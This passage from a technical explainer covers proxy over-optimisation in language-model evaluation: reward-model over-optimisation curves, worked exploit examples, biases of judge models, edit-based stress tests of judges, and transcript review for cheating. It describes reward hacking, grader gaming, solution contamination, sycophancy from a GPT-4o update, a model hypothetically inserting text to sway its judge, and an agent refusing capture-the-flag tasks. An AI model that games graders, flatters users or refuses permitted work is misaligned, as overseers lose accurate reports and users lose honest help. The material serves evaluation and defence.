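If the true value has variance 4 and the error has variance 1, an output that scores 10 has a true value of 8 on average. An honesty judge that gave slightly higher marks to British spelling would behave roughly like this. It would overrate the top-scoring answers, but a higher score would still indicate a more honest answer, so J would never fall. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

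The *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation moves outputs into a range where the old relationship between the score and the property no longer holds. Experts may have checked the honesty judge on answers with one or two caveats, where an extra caveat usually reflected real doubt. After tuning, every answer has ten caveats, and nobody has checked the judge on such answers. In a real instance from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), optimised models in some experiments wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

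The *causal* effect occurs when the proxy and the property are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the property. Careful writers check their facts and cite sources, so citations are a sign of accuracy. Training a model to add citations raises its score without making it check anything. An evaluator can look for this effect by adding citations to finished answers, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the score changes. The causal effect requires someone to intervene, unlike the regressional and extremal effects, which can arise from selection alone.

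In the *adversarial* effect, another agent with its own goals breaks the link between the score and the property. The agent could be the model, if it learned which phrasing the judge passes and used it to hide a false claim, or a company that tunes its model for a public test. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They warned that their results might no longer hold once models were capable of them, which is a greater concern now.

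### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation carefully in language models. They studied *reward models*, which are trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and used the gold model's score as J.

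They optimised in two ways. *Best-of-n selection* draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. To measure how far either method had moved the policy from its starting point π₀, they used the KL divergence,

KL = E[log(π(y)/π₀(y))], averaged over the outputs of the new policy π.

It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. With d = √KL, and J counted from its starting level, two curves fitted the results:

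- best-of-n selection: J = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: J = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later damage, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to the extremal effect.

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25. For best-of-n selection, J = d − 0.25d², which peaks at d = 2 with a gain of 1. The KL divergence there is 4. Since KL = log n − (n−1)/n, log n is about 5, so n is about 150. Past that point, more samples make the chosen answers worse, but the decline is slow. The gain reaches zero only at d = 4, which takes about 24 million samples.

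With the same α and β, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e³, or about 20, where the KL divergence is about 400. This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is safer. It moves the policy much further for the same effect, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. (The fitted values of α and β also differ between methods.)

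The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then still fit the data up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. A larger language model did not over-optimise more, although the researchers tried only two sizes. The main limitation is that the gold standard was itself a model, so the curves do not measure any gap between its labels and what people want.

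*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the data do not determine the curve's exact shape.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the starting policy picks responses without regard to value. A policy within a KL divergence of K can then gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this smallest and gives σ√(2K), which explains the square root in the earlier curves. A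 similar argument limits what M comparisons can support. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, then

gain in J ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling once K exceeds the logarithm. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the peak gain grew roughly as √log M while M went from 600 to 300,000. √log M grows by only 40% over that 500-fold increase, so more preference data lets a developer optimise only slightly further before J peaks. The fit had an R² of at least 0.947 in every setting, although plain log M often fit nearly as well.

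### A rare exploit, worked through

Smooth curves don't show what happens to individual outputs. Wahi's framework paper has a small example in which two flawed scorers rate the only five outputs a model can give.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
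| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

For scorer A, output 5 is the exploit. It is nearly worthless but always gets the highest score, so best-of-n selection returns it whenever it appears among the n samples. Each sample has a 0.5% chance of being output 5, so the chance that selection returns it is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 7.7% at n = 16 and 27% at n = 64.

| Samples (n) | Chance of returning the exploit | Ĵ | J |
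|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

J peaks at n = 8 and then falls while Ĵ keeps rising. At n = 64, output 4, a mediocre answer that scorer A overrates, makes up 65% of the selections and causes more of the loss than the exploit, output 5. An evaluator who looked only for the most blatant exploit would miss this. Checking the scorer beforehand might not help much, since an expert who read 100 random outputs would have a 61% chance of never seeing output 5.

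Scorer B makes its biggest mistake on the most common output. With this scorer, J falls from the start, and taking the better-scoring of two samples cuts it from 0.31 to 0.18. According to Wahi's summary, *Inference-time reward hacking in large language models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) identifies four regimes for methods that select among outputs. J can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and later recover. Knowing that a score is imperfect is therefore not enough to predict which will happen.

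The effect of optimisation depends partly on how often the scorer makes very large errors. In the earlier case, the score is the true value plus an independent error. If the error is normally distributed, fewer than 1% of errors beyond four standard deviations are also beyond five. Because extreme errors are so rare, a very high score most likely combines some error with a lot of true value, and J keeps rising. A *heavy-tailed* error takes extreme values much more often. If its tail is also sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, a very high score most likely comes from a single huge error. In the limit, the top-scoring outputs then have only average true value, the same as without optimisation.

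J can fall below its starting value only if the error depends on the true value, as it does when an exploit takes the place of a real answer. The tails of the error distribution also matter less for a judge that can only pass or fail an output, because its error on any one output is at most 1. With such a judge, the evaluator needs to know what share of the passes are false.

### What a correlation guarantees

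People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in behaviour they have already seen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make this the starting condition of their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. The score must have a positive correlation (r > 0) with the true value over the behaviour of some base policy.

They also prove a lower bound on the change in J. Write ΔJ and ΔĴ for the changes from the base policy, and σ and σ̂ for the standard deviations of the true value and the score under that policy. Then

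ΔJ/σ ≥ (1/r) × [ΔĴ/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The χ² divergence is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's outputs. It penalises large increases in an output's probability far more heavily than KL does. If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, J must have risen, even though nobody has measured it after the optimisation. For tasks with many steps, the bound compares how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there.

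The guarantee weakens quickly as optimisation increases. For best-of-n selection without tied scores, χ² = (n−1)²/(2n−1), which grows about as fast as n/2. Suppose the scores for a prompt are normally distributed. At n = 16, the expected score rises by 1.77 standard deviations and χ² is about 7.3, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if r is above 0.76. At n = 64, r has to be above 0.91. J may well improve at lower correlations, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. The bound also gives no guarantee for a policy that does things the base policy never does.

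Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In one, a controller steers some of the cars in traffic. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. The optimised controller blocked the on-ramps, so cars already on the highway sped up while those on the ramps never moved.

In the setting with a language model and a reward model, optimisation without a penalty cut the gold score from 16.37 to 9.16. Optimisation with a χ² penalty raised the score to 16.94, and with the usual KL penalty it reached 16.81, with a spread of 0.27 between runs. Using a penalty clearly made a large difference in this setting, but the choice between the two made little.

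The kind of penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalties on the situations the policy reached improved on the base policy, but penalties on individual actions did not, because small changes in each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Agents also work in many small steps, so an evaluator who compares single replies before and after training could miss a large change in the situations an agent reaches.

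### Weights, selection, prompts and people

Developers can optimise for a score by training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs or revising its prompt. Wahi compares these three routes and finds that none is always more dangerous than the others. Training can make practically unreachable behaviour common, and the change is hard to read from the weights. Selection can return only what the model already produces, but it will find a rare exploit if enough outputs are sampled. Anyone can read a prompt, but a short edit can change behaviour on every later input. The boilerplate instruction that lifted a judge's pass rate to 80.0% was one such edit.

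For all three, limiting the change in behaviour also limits how much the gap Ĵ − J can grow. If the scorer's error always lies in a range of width W, the gap can grow by at most W√(KL/2). For a judge whose only mistakes are false passes, W is 1. A KL divergence of 0.02 then allows up to 10 extra false passes in every 100 answers, while a divergence of 2 allows 100, which makes the limit useless. Capping the length of a prompt edit does not guarantee a limit on the gap.

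Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested prompt optimisation with GEPA, a method in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. They built three tasks with flawed scores. One score rewarded agreeing with users' delusions, but only when the user trusted AI. The optimised prompts generally raised the score and lowered true performance. However, the researchers had told the rewriting model to look for hacks, because it seemed reluctant to suggest them otherwise. The result therefore shows that prompts can carry an exploit, but it does not show that ordinary prompt optimisation usually finds one. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model runs, but in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched its score.

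The routes also combine. If a new prompt raises an exploit's frequency from 0.5% to 5% of outputs, the chance that best-of-16 selection returns it rises from 7.7% to 56%. A developer who then trains on the selected outputs puts the exploit into the weights.

Choosing among finished versions of a model is a fourth way to separate the score from the property, though the people who do it may not think of it as optimisation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on the LMArena leaderboard before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the best rating among them would be about two standard errors too high by chance. A high rating may also reflect real differences between variants. Meta's best-placed entry was an experimental version that the company described as optimised for conversation, and the model it released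 to the public ranked far lower. Voters may have been rewarding a chatty style, which a developer can select for as easily as it can train for it.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, several of these routes operated at once in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI, its developer, updated the GPT-4o model on 25 April. Users soon found that the updated model flattered them, endorsed bad plans and validated their anger and doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

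The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before the release, the standard offline evaluations looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare the results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

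The A/B test could only have been a weak check on the new reward, because both depended on what users liked at the time. A user who enjoys flattery will rate it highly in both training and the test. The testers' unease was a more independent measure, but they did not quantify it. OpenAI did not publish figures on how much sycophancy had increased or how much each change had contributed, so the ratings' share of the blame is unclear. The case does show that proxy capture can occur even when a model does well on several measures, if those measures all miss the same problem.

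### Is harm the default?

Some researchers conclude that strong optimisation of any proxy will do harm unless something stops it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this outcome a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They argue that no written objective fully captures what developers want, and that training never satisfies the objective exactly. They then apply mathematical results on the gap between proxy and goal, which show that optimisation stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the gap, but becomes useless and then harmful as the gap's tail gets heavier. They think the useful case is unlikely, because a proxy leaves out many aspects of human preferences and the gap can grow along any of them. They want a limit on optimisation because nobody can locate in advance the point where it starts to do harm.

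The argument is weak where it moves from "could grow" to "unlikely". The results on tails cover particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues say that nobody can observe the relevant tails. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the harmful case is usual.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a result that sounds stronger. Suppose the world has finitely many states, people consider none of them perfect, and an AI's values may differ from human values on some fraction of the states. If that fraction allows the AI to misvalue even one state, it could have values that lead to the worst outcome under unlimited optimisation. Their example is a railway junction with four settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 (a crash). An AI that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1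 will choose the crash.

This proves that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. If the one error fell on a random setting and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, the AI would choose the crash only one time in 40. With very many states and many random errors, the AI would almost certainly rank a misjudged state highest, but that state would be typical rather than the worst. However, errors in training are not random, and an optimiser may create new ones.

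Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives the best-known argument that harm from optimising a proxy has a general cause. Neth restates and criticises this argument. In the model, the true value depends on several features of the world, and the proxy covers only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses some of them. Maximising the proxy therefore pushes every omitted feature to its minimum, because any resources still used on those features could raise the proxy instead. Under a further mathematical condition, compactness, the loss of true value can be arbitrarily large if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

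Neth points out that the true value may not be able to fall that far. Suppose the true value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither x nor y can go below zero, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25. Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. It is a serious loss from x = y = 3, where the true value is 6, but a small gain from x = y = 2, where it is 4. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any true value with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

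Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature that the proxy omits starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. For example, suppose an honesty judge can't detect what a model leaves out. If a model that volunteered nothing would be worse than the current one, however accurate its remaining statements were, then Actual Balance holds and a developer shouldn't maximise the judge's score.

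Even then, the result covers only the end of the process, not how soon J starts to fall. It also assumes that the omitted features compete with the proxy for resources, but a model in training can often become more accurate and more forthcoming at once. The reply that imperfect proxies often help has its strongest support in such cases. Gao and colleagues' curves rise before they fall, restrained optimisation beat the base policy in each of Laidlaw and colleagues' settings, and automated AI researchers have improved models' safety by optimising benchmarks. The reply holds when the starting point is poor, the pressure is limited, or large errors are rare or do not change the ranking. The case for harm is much stronger when a developer keeps optimising a fixed score that leaves out something the model currently does well.

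Neth suggests stopping when the true value starts to fall, which requires knowing only the direction of change in J. Even that can take many expert judgements. Suppose experts pass or fail each output, and the true pass rate drops from 68% to 63%, like the first decline in Wahi's example. They would need to judge about 1,400 outputs at each point to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. By the time the rate had fallen to 35%, they would need fewer than 40.

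## Testing the scorer before it is used

To find weaknesses in a score before quality falls, evaluators can edit outputs in known ways and check whether the score changes when it should. This test takes little effort and can expose a feature that an optimiser would exploit. However, it can't show whether the proxy suits the property, and evaluators still have to read finished runs.

### Two kinds of edit

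The evaluator first collects outputs that people have labelled for the property without seeing the scores. These should include outputs that the scorer rates very highly, such as winners of best-of-n selection, because a random sample may contain few of the features that optimisation will make common.

The score should stay the same when the evaluator changes an output's form but keeps its content, for instance by padding an answer, turning its paragraphs into bullet points, making its tone more cheerful, or swapping the order in which a judge sees two answers. It should fall when the evaluator makes the content worse but keeps the length, layout and tone the same, for instance by inserting a false claim or breaking a step in the reasoning.

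*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two trivial judges to show that a scorer can do perfectly on either test alone and still be useless. Let S be the share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and R the share of harmful edits that change it. A judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges average 0.5, which hides the difference between them, so evaluators should report both S and R. Because a stricter pass mark changes both numbers, Chen and colleagues ask every judge for a graded score, apply the pass marks themselves, and compare R only among judges with S of at least 0.90.

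A few controls make the results easier to interpret. Scoring the same output twice shows how much the score varies by chance. An empty answer should get the lowest score. This control would have exposed the automatic 3s in Wahi's prototype at once. If an answer with its sentences in random order scores as well as the original, the scorer is probably responding to vocabulary instead of argument. A fluent, accurate answer to a different question should also fail.

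### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the honesty judge rates answers from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. The evaluator scores five answers twice, then makes two edits, first separately and then together.

| Answer | Original | Scored again | Stock phrases added | False claim inserted | Both edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
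| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

The sensitivity to form is 8.2 − 6.4 = 1.8 points, and the sensitivity to content is 6.4 − 5.2 = 1.2 points. Repetition moves single scores by up to a point but leaves the mean alone, so chance needs no correction here. (If the stock phrases had raised some scores and lowered others, the mean would have hidden it, and the average size of the change would be the better measure.)

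With five answers, the 95% intervals are about one point either way, so the evaluator can't tell which sensitivity is larger. Whichever is larger, the judge is unfit for training or selection. With both edits, each answer contains a false claim, yet none scores below its original and the number of passes rises from two to four. A developer who tuned a model against this judge would be rewarding it for adding stock phrases, which would make up for the points lost to false claims. The developer could delete the phrases before scoring and run the whole test again with new phrases of doubt that the filter wasn't built to remove.

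### Checking the edits

These calculations assume that a harmless edit really is harmless, which is hard to ensure. Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. To check the edits, three people compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. A pair counted only if at least two of them read the change as intended, and a type of edit counted only if their average agreement was at least 0.75.

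Padding failed this check because the model that wrote the edits had added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but assert something new. In the first batch, a majority of annotators saw a change in the strength of the claim in 67.4% of 46 pairs. An automatic filter for such phrases cut this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about whether a more precise description changes what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues dropped both types of edit that add length, so their value of S covers only layout, register and clause order.

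Across seven judge models, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the harmful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the harmful edits. Judges detected a stronger quantifier ("all basins" for "this basin") 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge only 21.0% of the time. The last figure is worrying for an honesty judge, since deleting "may" is one of the simplest ways to overstate a finding. These were mostly small, cheap models, and a judge may respond to an edit without its score crossing the cut-off. Even so, the results suggest that stable verdicts under harmless edits are not enough to show that a judge is sound.

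### From a test to a flag

The Evaluator Stress Test (Akter et al., 2026) uses the same separation to detect gaming. It makes controlled changes to form and content and measures how much of a score depends on each. A gain is suspect if it depends on form and probably real if it depends on content. A separate check confirms that the form edits preserved the meaning. Without it, a scorer that correctly responded to a change in meaning would look exploitable.

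On 1,200 language-model cases with human labels, the test had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. About 26 of every 100 flags were false alarms, and the test missed about 21 of every 100 gamed cases. It is accurate enough to decide which outputs a person reads first, but not to delete flagged outputs automatically or treat unflagged ones as clean.

Precision also depends on how common gaming is. If 30% of the labelled cases were gamed, the reported figures imply that the test flags about 12% of honest cases. If the error rates stay the same but only 5% of a developer's own outputs are gamed, about one flag in four will be correct. A developer should therefore label a sample of its own outputs before acting on flags.

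### How biased are current judge models?

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested a range of form edits on judges that choose the better of two answers. For each edit, it measured the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed when the same prompt was sent again. The table gives this excess per 100 verdicts for five judges from 2026 (including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and two older ones.

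| Edit | Five judges of 2026 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two answers | 1 to 6 | 21 | 37 |
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 29 to 38 | 30 | 17 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 26 to 35 | 14 | 7 |
| Padding on the better answer | 10 to 19 | 4 | 7 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 0 to 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 1 to 6 | 3 | 15 |
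| Irrelevant note about one assistant | −1 to 2 | 4 | 4 |

Position bias, probably the best-known fault of judge models, has nearly disappeared in this group, but the judges are still sensitive to tone and citations. Lukassen and colleagues also corrupted the reasoning in the better answer while keeping its correct result. The 2026 judges missed this in 2% to 10% of cases, compared with 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

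The direction of a bias matters as much as its size. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but the newer judges penalise both padding and emotion. When the better answer had an emotional tone, its share of the verdicts fell by 55 to 77 points. The same tone on the worse answer changed almost nothing, because that answer was losing anyway. A test that edits only the worse answer will miss most of a penalty, and may even make it look like accuracy. A model optimised against such a judge would learn to remove the features it penalises. If the judge can't tell real citations from invented ones, this training could lead the model to stop citing sources.

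Some of this sensitivity may be justified. The citations were fake and some were implausible, which was a reason to distrust them. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions, which may also be less clear than the originals. One angry rewrite of an arithmetic answer opens with a complaint about having to spell everything out. The original answers in that part of the test differed mainly in clarity, so a judge that ranked a muddled rewrite lower may have been right. Only human ratings of the same rewrites could settle this.

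*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) examined about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on padding, because the study measured natural differences in length, where longer answers may also contain more content. Lukassen and colleagues added redundant text to a fixed answer, which is closer to what an optimiser would do.

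Norman and colleagues also show that repeating a test isn't enough to detect position bias. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with themselves almost perfectly (above 0.95), but how often they chose the answer in a given position differed by over 10 percentage points from the 50% expected of a fair judge. Across all 21 judges, this deviation ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest, so a result for one model is weak evidence about a cheaper model in the same family.

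The same holds when developers convert a judge into another format. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100 when told that most people preferred the worse answer, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27 in 100. Under several edits, a typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts even though its verdict stayed the same. A developer who uses that probability as a training reward would reward the edit even where no verdict changes.

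Adding more judges helps less when they make the same errors. Five judges that all overrate stock phrases, for example, would pass the same answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that juries of judge models gained little because their errors were not independent. By its formula, the majority vote of five judges, each right 80% of the time, would be right 94% of the time if their errors were independent, but 82% of the time if their votes had a correlation of 0.5.

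### False passes and overall agreement

Evaluators usually validate a judge by its agreement with human labels, but raw agreement can make the judge look better than it is. On MT-Bench, a popular set of human comparisons between chat answers, Norman and colleagues found that 85% raw agreement corresponds to a chance-corrected agreement of only about 0.48. The labels may also be too easy to predict. Chen and colleagues trained predictors that saw only surface features such as length and punctuation, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in four public sets of paired answers. RewardBench, a test for reward models, was designed to prevent a bias towards long answers, and as a result, always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of pairs. An evaluator should run a length-only rule on the same labels and measure how much better the judge does.

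For proxy capture, the *false-pass rate*, the share of bad outputs that the scorer passes, is more useful than overall agreement. The honesty judge passed 5 of 55 bad outputs (9%) before tuning and 35 of 55 (64%) afterwards. When bad outputs are rare, overall agreement can be high even if the scorer passes most of them. If 90 of 100 agent runs succeed, a judge that passes every run is right 90% of the time but has a false-pass rate of 100%.

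Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, argue that this rate should decide whether a judge of agents is fit for use. An agent can confirm a booking politely when the booking has in fact failed, and a judge that credits the confirmation lets a broken agent through. Failing a good run usually costs only a retry. (For refusals the balance may differ, since over-refusal has costs of its own.)

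Quinn and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a judge's rubric and kept versions that agreed with the true outcomes of labelled runs. They then froze the rubric and tested it on new tasks. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service and checks the final state of the database, the false-pass rate was 11.5%, against 17.3% with a generic rubric. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak. One small model served as both agent and judge, and the whole difference comes from three runs. They report that the gain in overall agreement is not significant (p = 0.248), and the drop in false passes depends on the same three runs, so it is no better supported.

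Evaluators need many bad outputs to show that a scorer's false-pass rate is low. If a scorer correctly rejects all 60 failed runs in a test, its true false-pass rate could still be nearly 5%. To establish a lower limit, evaluators have to collect or construct more failures, and the harmful edits are a convenient source.

### When the score and the check read the same text

A score can also agree with a simple check because both depend on the same few words. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) gives an example from XSTest, a set of prompts for studying refusals. A score was meant to find prompts that one model refuses and another complies with. It compared the wording of the first 50 characters of the two responses, and the check looked for refusal keywords in the same 50 characters.

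Such a score is usually measured by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The score's AUC was 0.985 against the keyword check but only 0.592 against a judgement of the complete responses. For a question about stealing a car, one model opened with "Here's a thinking process" and the other with "I cannot provide instructions". The score and the check both indicated a disagreement, though both models went on to refuse. Eleven of the 13 pairs the check flagged were like this.

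People disagree about what counts as a refusal, and the result in this example changes with the labels, so Weon and Kang rely instead on a controlled experiment with HotpotQA, where answers are right or wrong. They kept the score, the check and the task fixed and varied only how much of each response the score and the check used. At 50 characters, the AUC against the check was 0.184 higher than the AUC against correctness. At 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. The 50-character version agreed most with the check but ranked responses by correctness no better than chance, so an evaluator who looked only at agreement with the check would have chosen the worst version.

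Weon and Kang's remedy is to apply the check only to text that the score didn't read, because the complete output still contains the shared words. If the agreement between the check and the score then largely disappears, the shared text plausibly caused it. The test doesn't prove this, and the evaluator still needs labels for the property itself. The test also requires the original outputs, and only three of the eleven outside cases that Weon and Kang examined could support it. A count of cautious phrases would be a poor check on the honesty judge for the same reason, and would agree with the judge most in the cases where the judge is easiest to fool.

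### Predicting the gain from mild optimisation

Edits reveal particular weaknesses, but they don't show whether optimising the score would help overall. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) estimates this from outputs that several people have rated. Several ratings of each output give a steadier target than one, and the researchers can test the prediction on held-out outputs.

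They model mild optimisation as a gradual shift of weight towards outputs with high scores. If K is the KL divergence from the starting distribution, the expected gain in human ratings is approximately

gain ≈ A√K + BK.

The two coefficients come from the rated outputs. Write Z for the score, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and R′ for an output's human rating minus the average rating. Then

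A = √2 E[R′Z] and B = E[R′Z²] − ⅔ E[R′Z] E[Z³].

A is large when people prefer the outputs that score well. B corrects for the shift in weight towards the top scores. Its first part is negative when outputs with extreme scores have below-average ratings, and its second part adjusts for a lopsided distribution of scores. Correlation with human ratings isn't enough to test a score, because two scores can have the same correlation and still differ in B. The formula has the same shape as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, but its coefficients can be calculated before anyone optimises against the score.

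Suppose A = 0.5 and B = −0.4 on a five-point rating scale. At K = 0.10, the predicted gain is 0.158 − 0.040, or about 0.12 points. Using A alone would overstate the gain by about a third. A developer could use this prediction to decide whether the optimisation is worth doing.

Choi and colleagues estimated the coefficients from 30% of the outputs and predicted the gain on the other 70%. They did this for ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and for a GPT-4o judge. Their predictions had smaller errors than predictions that used A alone, assumed no gain, or relied on how consistent the raters were. More flexible curve-fitting methods did about as well.

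The researchers checked the predictions only for very gentle optimisation, up to K = 0.10. Even choosing the better of two samples exceeds that range, with K = log 2 − ½, or about 0.19. When the researchers trained a model on preference pairs, the gain was about half of what the idealised shift would give at the same K. That test also used a reward model in place of human raters. A positive forecast is a reason to try a small step and measure again. It doesn't show where quality will peak, and a negative B doesn't mean that quality will eventually collapse.

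### Exploits nobody thought to try

Passing all these tests shows only that a scorer resists the edits that were tested. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues found a weakness that earlier tests had not measured. They told judge models how a verdict would affect the future operation of the model under evaluation, and this skewed the verdicts, although the 1,520 responses stayed the same. An evaluator who edited only the answers would not have found this weakness. A model could presumably put a similar message into its own output.

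Edits also start from what a model writes today, so they would probably miss a rare exploit like the one in Wahi's five-output example. An optimiser can extend the list by attacking the scorer before training begins, for example with best-of-n selection or the prompt optimisation that Biddulph and Carroll used. Experts can then read the outputs whose scores rise most. The optimiser may find features that no person would have proposed. But if a short attack finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that a training run, which applies far more pressure, will find nothing either.

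## Finding captured outputs in transcripts

An exploit that gets past these tests leaves the final score looking normal. Two agents that submit the same correct answer get the same mark, even if one worked it out and the other found it on a website. Someone has to examine the *transcript*, the full record of a model's messages, reasoning and actions during a test, to tell them apart.

In 2025, researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported an analysis of 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting capture-the-flag challenges. In these challenges, an agent must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string, the flag. One model didn't engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. It sent hundreds of refusals instead, mostly through the tool for submitting answers. This wasn't proxy capture, because the model's score understated its ability, but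 a pass rate alone wouldn't reveal undeserved successes either.

### CAISI's review system

In late 2025 CAISI, the US standards centre, searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, describing the search, divide the cases into two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that gives the answer away, such as a published walkthrough. This is the leaked-answer fault, and a better grader would not fix it. In *grader gaming*, which is proxy capture, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

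CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains how the review works:

1. Several judge models read each transcript with a rubric for that benchmark. The rubric lists known ways to cheat, gives examples of what to include and exclude, and has an "other" category for anything new.
2. The judges also receive the original score and the intended solution.
3. For each suspected case, a judge returns a category, a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. A separate flag marks cases where cheating led directly to a successful solution.
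4. The system combines the judges' scores. For its published results, CAISI kept detections with an average confidence of at least 5.
5. People check every case of successful cheating before CAISI reports it.

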